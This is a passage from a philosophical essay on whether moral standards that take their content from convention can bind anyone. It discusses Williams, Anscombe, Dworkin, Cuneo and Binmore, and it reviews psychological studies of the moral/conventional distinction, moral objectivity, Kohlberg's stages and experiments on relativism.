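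Williams also doubts that moral standards must apply to everyone. Nobody today could live as a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai, so he thinks it can be pointless to call their whole way of life right or wrong. He calls this view the relativism of distance, and applies it to remote times rather than remote places, because all societies now have to deal with one another. But he thinks justice may be an exception. Past societies had their own ideas of justice, from which modern ones developed, and we can ask whether people accepted a hierarchy only because of the power it gave to those at the top. A standard that covers all the societies people have to deal with would be general enough to condemn the landowner, even if it did not cover the samurai.

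### Whether practical standards borrow their content

The claim that every specific standard gets its content from convention has some support. "Do not steal" gives little guidance until we know who owns what. But Anscombe distinguishes acts that are unjust in normal circumstances from acts that are unjust in themselves. Taking a man's machine without permission is normally unjust, though perhaps not if the only way to divert a flood is to blow it up. Arranging for a court to punish a man for something he clearly did not do is unjust in itself, and Anscombe thinks no circumstances could change this unless they changed what the act was.

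A defender of the collapse argument could reply that this standard also depends on convention, because courts and punishments are institutions. The standard does apply only where there are courts. But Anscombe notes that one way to punish an innocent man is to have a rule of law that "deems" him to have done what everyone knows he did not do. If convention determined the content of the standard, such a rule would make the punishment just, but it does not. The ban on torture is a clearer example, since torture requires no institution.

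"Borrows its content from convention" can also mean only that people learn their standards from the society they grow up in. That is probably true of almost everyone, but people also learn arithmetic from their society, and that does not make its answers conventional. McPherson argues that people can reach universal moral standards only through some particular tradition. He expects different traditions to converge on a common morality as long as they are "in good order", though they may differ about details.

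This is a good answer to the landowner, who dismissed the visitor's rule because she had learned it at home. McPherson's claim that traditions in good order converge is harder to test. The claim is trivial if a tradition counts as being in good order only when it agrees with the others, so he needs another way to identify such traditions. He also includes opposition to abortion and casual sex in traditional morality, but people who have thought carefully about these matters still disagree.

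Williams expects much less agreement. He thinks that any ethical life will include restraints on killing, injury and lying, but that these restraints can take very different forms, and that facts about human nature will not single out one form. If he is right, as he may well be, general standards still give some guidance, though it is incomplete. In the case of the two villages, several standards required everyone to get enough water to survive but disagreed about the rest. The collapse argument treats every part of morality as if the standards disagreed about it in the same way.

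### Which kind of scepticism would follow

Even if no standard were both general and practical, the kind of scepticism to adopt would depend on how the standards fell short.

| How general standards fall short | What would follow |
|---|---|
| They leave many cases open | Those cases have no single right answer unless a local rule supplies one, which is not scepticism |
| They settle cases, but nobody can find out how | Nobody has moral knowledge in those cases, though some moral claims may be true |
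| They settle cases, but give some people no reason to comply | Practical scepticism about those people |
| The words for them no longer express a concept | No claim that uses those words is true, though other words may do the same work |

The evidence about property and the extra water supports only the first row. Williams's doubts about convergence might support the second, though he applied them to very general moral claims, not to judgments about particular acts of brutality. The third row describes Foot's position in 1972, when she thought a villain might have no reason to change his ways. Anscombe would apply the fourth row to "morally wrong", but she thought "unjust" was a perfectly good replacement. To conclude that no moral standard binds anyone, a defender of the argument would need to extend the fourth row to every moral word or add a premise like Joyce's, that moral claims are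 false unless they give everyone an inescapable reason. Such a premise would threaten morality whether or not morality was conventional.

### Dworkin on denying moral truth

Ronald Dworkin would object to the conclusion for another reason. The conclusion implies that the landowner has no moral duty to free his slaves. Dworkin (1996), in *Objectivity and Truth*, argues that a claim like this is itself a moral position, so only a moral argument could establish it. He calls sceptics "archimedean" if they try to judge morality from outside, without relying on any moral claims, and he thinks this is impossible.

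Dworkin imagines three people arguing about abortion when a fetus has a serious abnormality. One thinks that abortion is forbidden, another that it is required, and the third that it is permitted but not required. A fourth person says that all three are mistaken because there are no moral facts. He thinks that this person has joined the argument, because she holds, like the third person, that it is a mistake to demand or oppose abortion on moral grounds.

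A sceptic might say that she is only rejecting a philosophical theory on which moral facts exist "out there". Dworkin replies that people who say abortion is objectively wrong usually mean that it would be wrong even if nobody thought so, which is another moral claim. To find a non-moral claim to reject, the sceptic would have to suppose that these people believe in moral particles that directly affect people's brains, but nobody believes in such particles, which Dworkin calls "morons".

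Error theorists answer that denying all moral beliefs is no more a moral position than denying all astrological beliefs is astrology, a comparison that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its entry on moral scepticism. When an error theorist says that it is not wrong to keep slaves, she means only that "it is wrong" is not true, not that people ought to leave the landowner alone. This answer shows that her position is consistent. It also shows that Dworkin's fourth person, who has no moral objection to anything, differs from the third, who would morally object to anyone who interfered with a permissible abortion.

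Dworkin's distinction still poses a problem for the collapse argument. He notes that some sceptics rely on a moral claim without noticing it. For example, people who say that morality is empty because all behaviour has causes usually believe that it is unfair to blame anyone for what they could not help. Someone who insists that a binding standard must be practical may likewise believe that it is unfair to hold people to a standard they cannot use to decide what to do. If so, he accepts at least one general principle of fairness, which he presumably does not think depends on his society's conventions, so he cannot conclude that no such principle binds anyone.

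### Cuneo on standards of belief

The American philosopher Terence Cuneo gives a different reply to moral sceptics in *The Normative Web* (2007). He argues that if there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts, which are facts about what people have reason to believe. Since there are epistemic facts, he concludes, there are moral facts too. Epistemic facts share the features that make moral facts seem strange to sceptics. For example, if tests clearly show that a man is ill, he has a reason to believe it, even if he would much rather not. If there were no epistemic facts, nobody would have a reason to believe anything, including moral scepticism.

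According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one argument for moral scepticism relies on the rule that nobody is justified in believing a claim unless its truth is needed for the best explanation of some independent fact. The sceptic adds that moral truths never explain any non-moral fact. Some philosophers reply that the injustice of slavery helps to explain why it ended. The rule also seems to fail its own test, because it is hard to think of any observation that we could explain only by supposing that the rule is true.

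The collapse argument has the same weakness. The standard "believe what the evidence supports" does not specify how strong the evidence must be. In many fields, researchers call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 per cent of the time, while particle physicists demand far stronger evidence before they announce a discovery. These thresholds are conventions. If standards that need conventions to make them specific cannot bind people, then no standard of belief binds anyone, and nobody is obliged to accept the argument's conclusion.

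Some sceptics answer Cuneo by denying that moral and epistemic facts are alike. They say that evidence makes a claim likely to be true without requiring anyone to believe it, and that people who want to believe truths therefore have a reason to follow the evidence. This is plausible, but a defender of morality can argue in the same way that cruelty causes suffering, so people who want others not to suffer have a reason to avoid it. The sceptic then has to insist that moral claims mean more than this, and whether they do is the question that Foot and Joyce address.

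Others accept that there are no inescapable reasons for belief. The philosopher Jonas Olson points out that an argument for error theory could still have true premises and a true conclusion, even if nobody had such a reason to accept it, so Cuneo has not shown that error theory is false. But a sceptic who gives this answer can no longer say that people who keep their moral beliefs are failing to believe as they ought.

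### Whether conventionalism is any safer

Hédoin (2018), in *Naturalism and Moral Conventionalism*, gives a reason to doubt that conventionalists can avoid scepticism, as defenders of the collapse argument assume they can. He argues that Binmore's theory of fairness is vulnerable to the moral sceptic because it gives the original position a naturalistic basis. He then considers a conventionalist defence of Binmore and concludes that it leads to a purely behaviourist view of morality, on which there is nothing special about morality or norms of fairness.

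Binmore (2007) thinks that everyday norms of fairness work like Rawls's original position. Ślepowroński explains in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore* that Binmore distinguishes a "game of life", whose rules include the laws of physics and biology, from a "game of morals", in which people choose a way of coordinating as if they did not know who they would be. On this account, only the rules of the game of life truly bind anyone, and people who follow the rules of the game of morals do so because they want to.

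One of Binmore's examples, which Ślepowroński uses to introduce the theory, helps show why this worries Hédoin. Adam and Eve want to meet and can choose between ten places. If they fail to meet, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2. The table shows four of the places.

| Place | Adam gets | Eve gets | Why they might choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 28 | 26 | Each gains 24 from meeting |
| 7 | 34 | 22 | Rational players with equal bargaining power would agree on it |
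| 8 | 40 | 18 | It gives the largest total |
| 9 | 44 | 8 | Only because it is their custom |

Suppose their custom is to meet at place 6. If Eve asks why she should go there, a conventionalist can say that Adam will be there and she will do much better by meeting him than by staying away. But she would get the same answer if their custom were to meet at place 9, since she would still get 8 by meeting him and only 2 by staying away. The answer explains why people keep to their customs, but it does not distinguish a fair custom from an unfair one. Binmore can add that people regard place 6 as fair, but this only describes how they came to think so, and the sceptic will ask whether they are right.

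Calling every conventionalist a behaviourist may be too harsh. Harman's conventions consist of people's intentions, and Southwood and Eriksson's norms are principles that people accept as requirements. Both accounts cover what people think as well as what they do. The sceptic can still ask why anyone should do what these people think is required.

Hédoin suggests that conventionalists can escape most of these difficulties by emphasising people's reasons for establishing a moral convention. This seems the most promising defence, but it depends on what those reasons are. If Adam and Eve established their custom out of self-interest, self-interest gives neither of them a reason to keep it when they would gain by cheating. If they established it because it was fair, or because people need something like it to live well, they relied on a standard other than the custom itself. Nieswandt, who thinks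 Binmore's conventionalism is superficial, bases her own on human need and so accepts a standard of this kind.

Anyone who thinks that all moral standards rest on convention faces a more general problem. They seem to believe that people ought to follow the conventions of their group. This principle is as general as any that Kant proposed, but it takes all its content from convention, because people cannot apply it until they know the local rules. If taking content from convention prevents a standard from binding people, the conventionalist's principle does not bind them either. If it does not, non-conventionalists may also take content from convention.

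The conventionalist might reply that the principle is just another convention. But then it cannot explain why conventions bind, since anyone who doubts that they do will doubt this one too. Or he might say that being bound by a rule is just belonging to a group that accepts and enforces it. It is then easy to show that the rule binds people, but the landowner's slaves are bound to obey him in exactly the same sense. Dworkin would add that this reply takes a moral position. He argues that people who say the wickedness of genocide consists in how people react to it must accept that genocide would stop being wicked if those reactions disappeared, or would not have been wicked if people had developed differently. A philosopher who says genocide is wrong by convention must accept something very similar.

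Conventionalism has an advantage against sceptics who doubt that anyone can have moral knowledge. People can learn their society's rules by living there, and it is much harder to find out what nobody could reasonably reject. But what they learn is mostly which morality their society accepts, and sceptics never denied that people can know this. Sextus knew the customs of his city as well as any conventionalist did. On the question of reasons, neither side is clearly safer. Conventionalists and non-conventionalists can both point to the disapproval of neighbours, which works on most people but not on the knave.

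Conventionalists may also be more vulnerable to the kind of reflection that Williams describes. A driver who learns that keeping left is only a convention has as much reason as before to keep left, because the explanation for the rule is also a reason to follow it. But a labourer in a caste society may learn that her people call their arrangements fair because those arrangements have long matched the balance of power, as Binmore's theory would suggest. This explanation gives her no reason to respect the arrangements, and if convention was all that supported them, she has no other reason to think them fair.

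## What psychological studies show

When the labourer learns that her society's arrangements rest only on convention, she may give up on morality or start to judge those arrangements by some other standard. Psychologists have studied what people do in her position, and whether people think of moral rules as conventions. Their findings are relevant because several arguments in the dispute rely on claims about what people ordinarily believe. But the findings cannot settle what morality rests on, since most people could be wrong about that.

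### Turiel's task

In the 1970s the American psychologist Elliot Turiel began comparing children's reactions to two kinds of misbehaviour. Some acts hurt another child, such as pushing him off a swing. Others broke a school rule, such as wearing pyjamas to class or calling the teacher by her first name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, the researcher asks the child whether the act is wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the head teacher said there was no rule against it, and whether it would be wrong in another school or country. Finally, the child explains why it is wrong.

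Turiel classed a child's judgment as moral if the child thought the act would be wrong anywhere, even with permission, and as conventional if the child thought permission or a different place could make it acceptable. He expected children to explain moral judgments by appealing to harm, justice or rights, and conventional ones by appealing to rules, custom or the need for order.

The early results fitted this very well, with most children drawing the distinction by their fourth birthday. This counted against the view of Turiel's teacher, Lawrence Kohlberg, that young children regard wrong acts simply as acts that get people punished. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many children judge by their third birthday that hitting is wrong and explain that it causes harm. The combined results of 18 studies of 2,707 children, whose average age was about seven, show a moderate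 difference between the two kinds of judgment that grows with age.

Even small children think of the rule against hitting differently from a dress code. This does not refute conventionalism, partly because a head teacher's permission is not a convention. A child could believe that hitting is wrong by a convention of her whole society and still deny that a head teacher can cancel that convention, just as he cannot change which side of the road people drive on. Asking children about other countries is a better test. But people can follow a convention without knowing that it has an alternative, as the isolated society does with its language in Burge's example.

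The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that researchers sometimes show that a judgment is moral rather than conventional and then write as if they had shown it to be true. A racist's judgment, for example, could count as moral under Turiel's test and still be false.

### Offensive acts that harm nobody

Richard Shweder and his colleagues doubted that people everywhere limit morality to harm, justice and rights. In a 1987 study, they compared Americans in Chicago with Hindus around a temple in Bhubaneswar, India. The Hindus thought it seriously wrong for a man to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death, and they treated this as a moral matter. Turiel and two colleagues replied that these Hindus also believed that eating the chicken would keep the father's soul from salvation. The two groups might therefore have the same idea of morality and disagree only about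 whether the act harms the father.

Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, tried to avoid this problem by asking people whether anyone was hurt. They interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, wealthy Porto Alegre and poorer Recife. In each city they interviewed 30 adults and 30 children from a richer group and the same numbers from a poorer one. The richer adults were all university students.

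The stories included a woman who cuts up an old national flag to clean her bathroom, a family that eats its dog after a car has killed it, and a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking it. The interviewers asked participants to imagine two countries, one where people often do what the story describes and one where they never do. Participants could answer that both customs were all right or that one was bad. The table shows the percentage of adults who thought one was bad.

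| Group | Pushing a child off a swing | Ignoring a school uniform rule | Five offensive acts, average | The same five, counting only answers from people who found the act harmless but upsetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 83 | 40 | 70 | 76 |
| Recife, students | 50 | 14 | 26 | 33 |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 87 | 20 | 64 | 79 |
| Porto Alegre, students | 60 | 13 | 29 | 28 |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 87 | 10 | 63 | 60 |
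| Philadelphia, students | 67 | 7 | 14 | 10 |

Social class made more difference than country. Most of the poorer adults condemned the offensive acts wherever they took place, even when they could not name a victim. The students were much more tolerant, and between a third and a half would not even say that a custom of pushing children off swings was bad. Some may have thought that custom could make it acceptable, while others may have been reluctant to criticise foreigners.

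The children condemned more than the adults did. Among the poorer children in Recife, 87 per cent thought it wrong everywhere to ignore a uniform rule, and all of them thought it wrong everywhere to push a child off a swing. Haidt and colleagues found no reliable difference between that group's judgements of the moral and conventional stories, although the interviewers had told all the children beforehand that some customs may differ.

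Turiel's supporters have some grounds for objecting to the questions Haidt's team used. The team asked whether someone should stop or punish the person, but people also punish breaches of convention. It did not ask whether an authority could permit the act. Renatas Berniūnas and his colleagues later used questions much closer to Turiel's, about acts such as defecating in a Buddhist temple, and still found that people treated many acts as moral violations while calling them harmless.

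Other researchers think people see more harm than the stories suggest. Shaun Nichols found that Americans thought it wrong for a dinner guest to spit in his own glass before drinking, even if the host allowed it, and he attributed this to disgust. Edward Royzman and two colleagues repeated the experiment and also asked whether the spitting affected anyone badly. Seventy-one per cent said it affected the other guests, and these people were more likely to think the host's permission made no difference. Royzman (2011) reports that perceived harm was also the best predictor in a case of incest between siblings. In Haidt's data, however, the groups that condemned the most were guided more by whether an act would upset them than by whether they thought it hurt anyone.

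If Haidt is right, many people regard even more of morality as independent of convention than Turiel supposed. This weakens one argument for non-conventionalism, even though it might seem to support the view. Non-conventionalists often appeal to the common conviction that torture would be wrong whatever a society had agreed. But many people have a similar conviction about cleaning a bathroom with the flag, which has its meaning only by convention. So such a conviction does not by itself show that a rule is independent of convention. For torture, non-conventionalists can add that the victim's pain does not depend on convention.

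### Harmful acts in other times and under authority

Even the rules against harm may seem less independent of custom when researchers ask about more serious acts than those of the school playground. Almost all the early studies, including one of imprisoned murderers, used acts such as pulling hair. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, asked 1,635 adults online about harsher acts. In one story, an officer on a cargo ship gives a drunken sailor five lashes. Many respondents said this was all right if it happened 300 years ago, when it was common practice, but not if it happened in 2004. Few changed their answer about slavery with the setting, since 11 per cent said it was all right in ancient Greece and Rome and 7 per cent said the same of the American South.

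Other stories concerned authority. Each participant read one version in which a law or superior permitted the act and another in which it was forbidden. The table gives the percentage who said the act was "OK".

| Act | When permitted | When forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing commandos in training | 58 | 9 |
| Hitting | 52 | 14 |
| A teacher spanking a disruptive pupil | 44 | 5 |
| Whipping | 22 | 6 |
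| Abusing prisoners | 15 | 1 |
| Pulling hair | 14 | 4 |

Kelly and colleagues conclude that many people do not think the wrongness of harmful acts is independent of authority. This holds for some of the acts, but a ban can also add a reason against an act that was already wrong. A teacher who spanks a pupil against orders is disobedient as well as harsh. The first column alone is therefore more informative. In it, 85 per cent still objected to abusing prisoners and 86 per cent to pulling hair.

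The commandos are different because the mock interrogations prepare them for capture. Someone can accept rough training for that purpose without thinking that the Pentagon can make cruelty right. They may just trust the Pentagon to know whether the training works. Similarly, a non-conventionalist could think that whipping was easier to excuse on a ship with no other means of keeping order. The study does not show how many participants reasoned like this. The order in which they read the two versions also affected their answers in most of the stories.

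Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral Parochialism and Contextual Contingency Across Seven Societies*, extended this research beyond American internet users. They found that people tend to condemn a harmful act less severely if it happened long ago or far away, or if an authority approved of it. They suggested that people evolved to care most about wrongs that could affect them. Piazza and Sousa (2016), in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, objected that most participants had not softened their judgment at all. Fessler's team replied that the effect remained in six of the seven societies even when they counted only whether people called the act wrong.

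Both sides may be right, since an average can fall when only a minority changes its mind. Someone who judges an ancient killing less harshly also need not think that custom made it permissible. People often blame a man less for doing what everyone around him approved of, while still believing he acted wrongly. A visitor could think this about the landowner who keeps slaves.

### Whether people think morality is objective

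Turiel's questions are about particular acts. Other researchers have asked more directly whether people think there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone believes. The answer matters for the error theory, because Mackie and Joyce assume that people ordinarily claim a special authority for their moral judgments.

In a 2008 study, Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley told Princeton students that somebody disagreed with them and asked whether that person must be mistaken or whether neither of them need be. The students treated moral statements as nearly as objective as scientific ones, and as much more objective than statements about manners or taste. But this varied with the issue, and they were far more likely to see an objective answer about robbery than about abortion. In later work, Goodwin and Darley found that people consider a moral claim more objective when they think most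 others agree with it, although perceived agreement is a poor guide to whether a claim's truth depends on agreement.

People's judgments about moral disagreement also depend on who disagrees. In 2011, Hagop Sarkissian and his colleagues asked students about a man who stabs a passer-by to test his new knife. If two classmates disagreed about whether this was wrong, participants tended to say that at least one of them must be mistaken. They were less sure if one came from an isolated warrior tribe, and they tended to reject the claim if one was an alien who cared only about increasing the number of pentagons in the universe. Some participants may have doubted that the alien was making a moral judgment at all.

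More recent studies find less belief in objectivity. In 2020 Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Wright, who explained the possible answers more carefully, found that most participants favoured views on which moral truth depends on people or does not exist. In 2022 Pölzler, Lieuwe Zijlstra and Jacob Dijkstra asked about moral progress, knowledge and error. Most participants did not think of these as objective, and neither did most of a sample of philosophers and philosophy students.

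Such answers are hard to interpret. Lance Bush and David Moss argue that most people do not understand the questions as researchers intend them. A participant who says neither side need be mistaken might mean that the two are imagining different circumstances, or that it would be rude to call someone wrong. Even if the recent findings are right, they give conventionalists only limited support. Someone who denies that moral truths are objective may think each person decides for himself what is right, which is no closer to conventionalism than to its rival. The findings are a bigger problem for error theorists, because if people do not claim objective authority for their moral judgments, the lack of such authority does not make those judgments false.

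### Students who gave up conventional morality

Kohlberg's research bears on what happens to people who stop relying on their society's rules. He told people stories such as that of Heinz, whose wife is dying and who steals a drug he cannot afford, and classified their reasoning by the reasons they gave rather than by whether they approved of the theft. He described six stages in three levels:

- **Preconventional:** people try to avoid punishment (stage 1) or to get what they want (stage 2).
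- **Conventional:** people want others to approve of them (stage 3) or think that everyone must uphold law and order (stage 4).
- **Postconventional:** people judge laws by whether they serve the purposes for which a society could agree to have them (stage 5) or by universal principles of justice (stage 6).

In Kohlberg's theory, "conventional" describes how someone reasons, not a theory about what makes moral rules binding. A conventional thinker at stage 4 relies on accepted morality but may believe that God laid it down. Postconventional thinkers use a critical morality, so if Kohlberg is right that they exist, some people reject custom as the final authority without becoming sceptics.

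However, Kohlberg and Richard Kramer reported in 1969 that some young men seemed to go backwards. They had been interviewing the same American boys for years, and about a fifth of those who went to college dropped from a mixture of stages 4 and 5 at school to something like stage 2. These students now said that morality was relative and that people should do as they liked. One of them, a former president of his school's student council, had stolen a gold watch from a friend at work. He said the friend was too trusting and needed to learn what the world was like. He felt no guilt, but was frustrated because the friend insisted that he must have mislaid the watch.

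This looks like the path that defenders of the collapse argument predict, but by the age of 25 all of these students had returned to a mixture of stages 4 and 5. Kohlberg later decided that they had never gone back to stage 2, and he placed them at stage 4½, between the conventional and postconventional levels. People at this stage have seen that their society's rules are partly arbitrary but have not yet found principles to replace them. The students often blamed society itself, so they were still relying on a standard that they thought society had failed to meet.

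Later research makes even the temporary fall uncertain. In 1983 Anne Colby, Kohlberg and two colleagues published results for 58 of the boys, whom they had followed for about twenty years. Using a revised scoring method, they found that people moved down between interviews only about one time in twenty, which could be due to measurement error. John Michael Murphy and Carol Gilligan, however, found that some former Harvard students remained relativists in certain respects as adults. They did not consider this a failure, because they thought these people had learned from experience that real moral problems depend on context and may have no single right answer.

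These studies show that a person can reject conventional morality, become a relativist and then arrive at moral principles, but not that those principles are correct. Kohlberg had already ranked principled reasoning above relativism, so he relied on a philosophical judgment when he described the students' return from relativism as progress. A sceptic could say that these young men lost their nerve as they got jobs and started families. The samples were also small, and Kohlberg's included only boys from the Chicago area.

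### Fishkin's interviews

James Fishkin tried to find out why people become subjectivists, among whom he included people who think moral judgments have no objective basis. In *Beyond Subjective Morality* (1984), he used interviews to distinguish seven positions, according to how much people claimed for their moral judgments. At one end are absolutists, who think their principles are beyond all rational question and have no exceptions. At the other are amoralists, who refuse to make moral judgments even about themselves. Between them is what he calls minimal objectivism, the view that some moral judgments are valid for everyone, but that they can have exceptions and reasonable people may question them.

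Fishkin noticed that many subjectivists agreed with absolutists about what a valid morality would be. When these subjectivists found that they could not prove their principles to everybody, or that the principles had exceptions, they concluded that morality was only a matter of personal opinion. For example, a student who cannot make the landowner admit that slavery is wrong might decide that her own view is just how she feels.

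She would probably not reason the same way about medicine. If a doctor cannot convince a stubborn patient that smoking is harmful, it does not follow that the harm is only the doctor's opinion. Fishkin's diagnosis explains why someone might move too quickly from rejecting custom to rejecting morality, without noticing the positions in between. It does not refute subjectivism, which may have better arguments, and minimal objectivists still have to explain what makes their judgments valid. These interviews also cannot establish how common the mistake is, because Fishkin did not interview a random sample, and an interviewer who keeps asking for reasons may push people into positions they had never considered.

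### Experiments on cheating and giving

Some psychologists have tested whether brief exposure to relativism makes people behave worse. In 2013 Tage Rai and Keith Holyoak gave some participants a relativist argument for tolerating female circumcision and others an absolutist argument against it. Those who read the relativist argument were more likely to cheat in a raffle than the second group or a control group. In another experiment, people who read a relativist definition of morality said they would be more willing to commit petty theft.

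In the same year, Liane Young and A. J. Durwin studied generosity. A canvasser collecting for poor children asked some passers-by whether they agreed that some things are simply right or wrong wherever a person comes from. She asked others whether they agreed that culture and upbringing shape people's values, so that moral questions have no absolute answers. People asked the first question were about twice as likely to give as people asked the second, who gave about as often as people asked neither. The first question therefore seems to have encouraged giving, rather than the second discouraging it. In a second experiment, conducted online, the first kind of question also made people say they would give more.

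In both papers, the second experiment measured only what people said they would do, so it did not replicate the effect on behaviour. In 2008, Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler reported a similar experiment in which people cheated more after reading that free will is an illusion, but Thomas Nadelhoffer and his colleagues could not reproduce this result in 2020. Other laboratories need to confirm the effects of a single question or short passage, using larger samples, before these effects can support a general claim about relativism.

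Even if the effects are real, the experiments do not measure scepticism, because a person who cheats in a raffle may still believe that cheating is wrong. The results also fit the collapse argument badly. The relativist passages encouraged people to think of morality as the product of a culture, which is close to conventionalism. The canvasser's first question suggested that some things are wrong everywhere, as non-conventionalists believe, and the people who heard it gave more.
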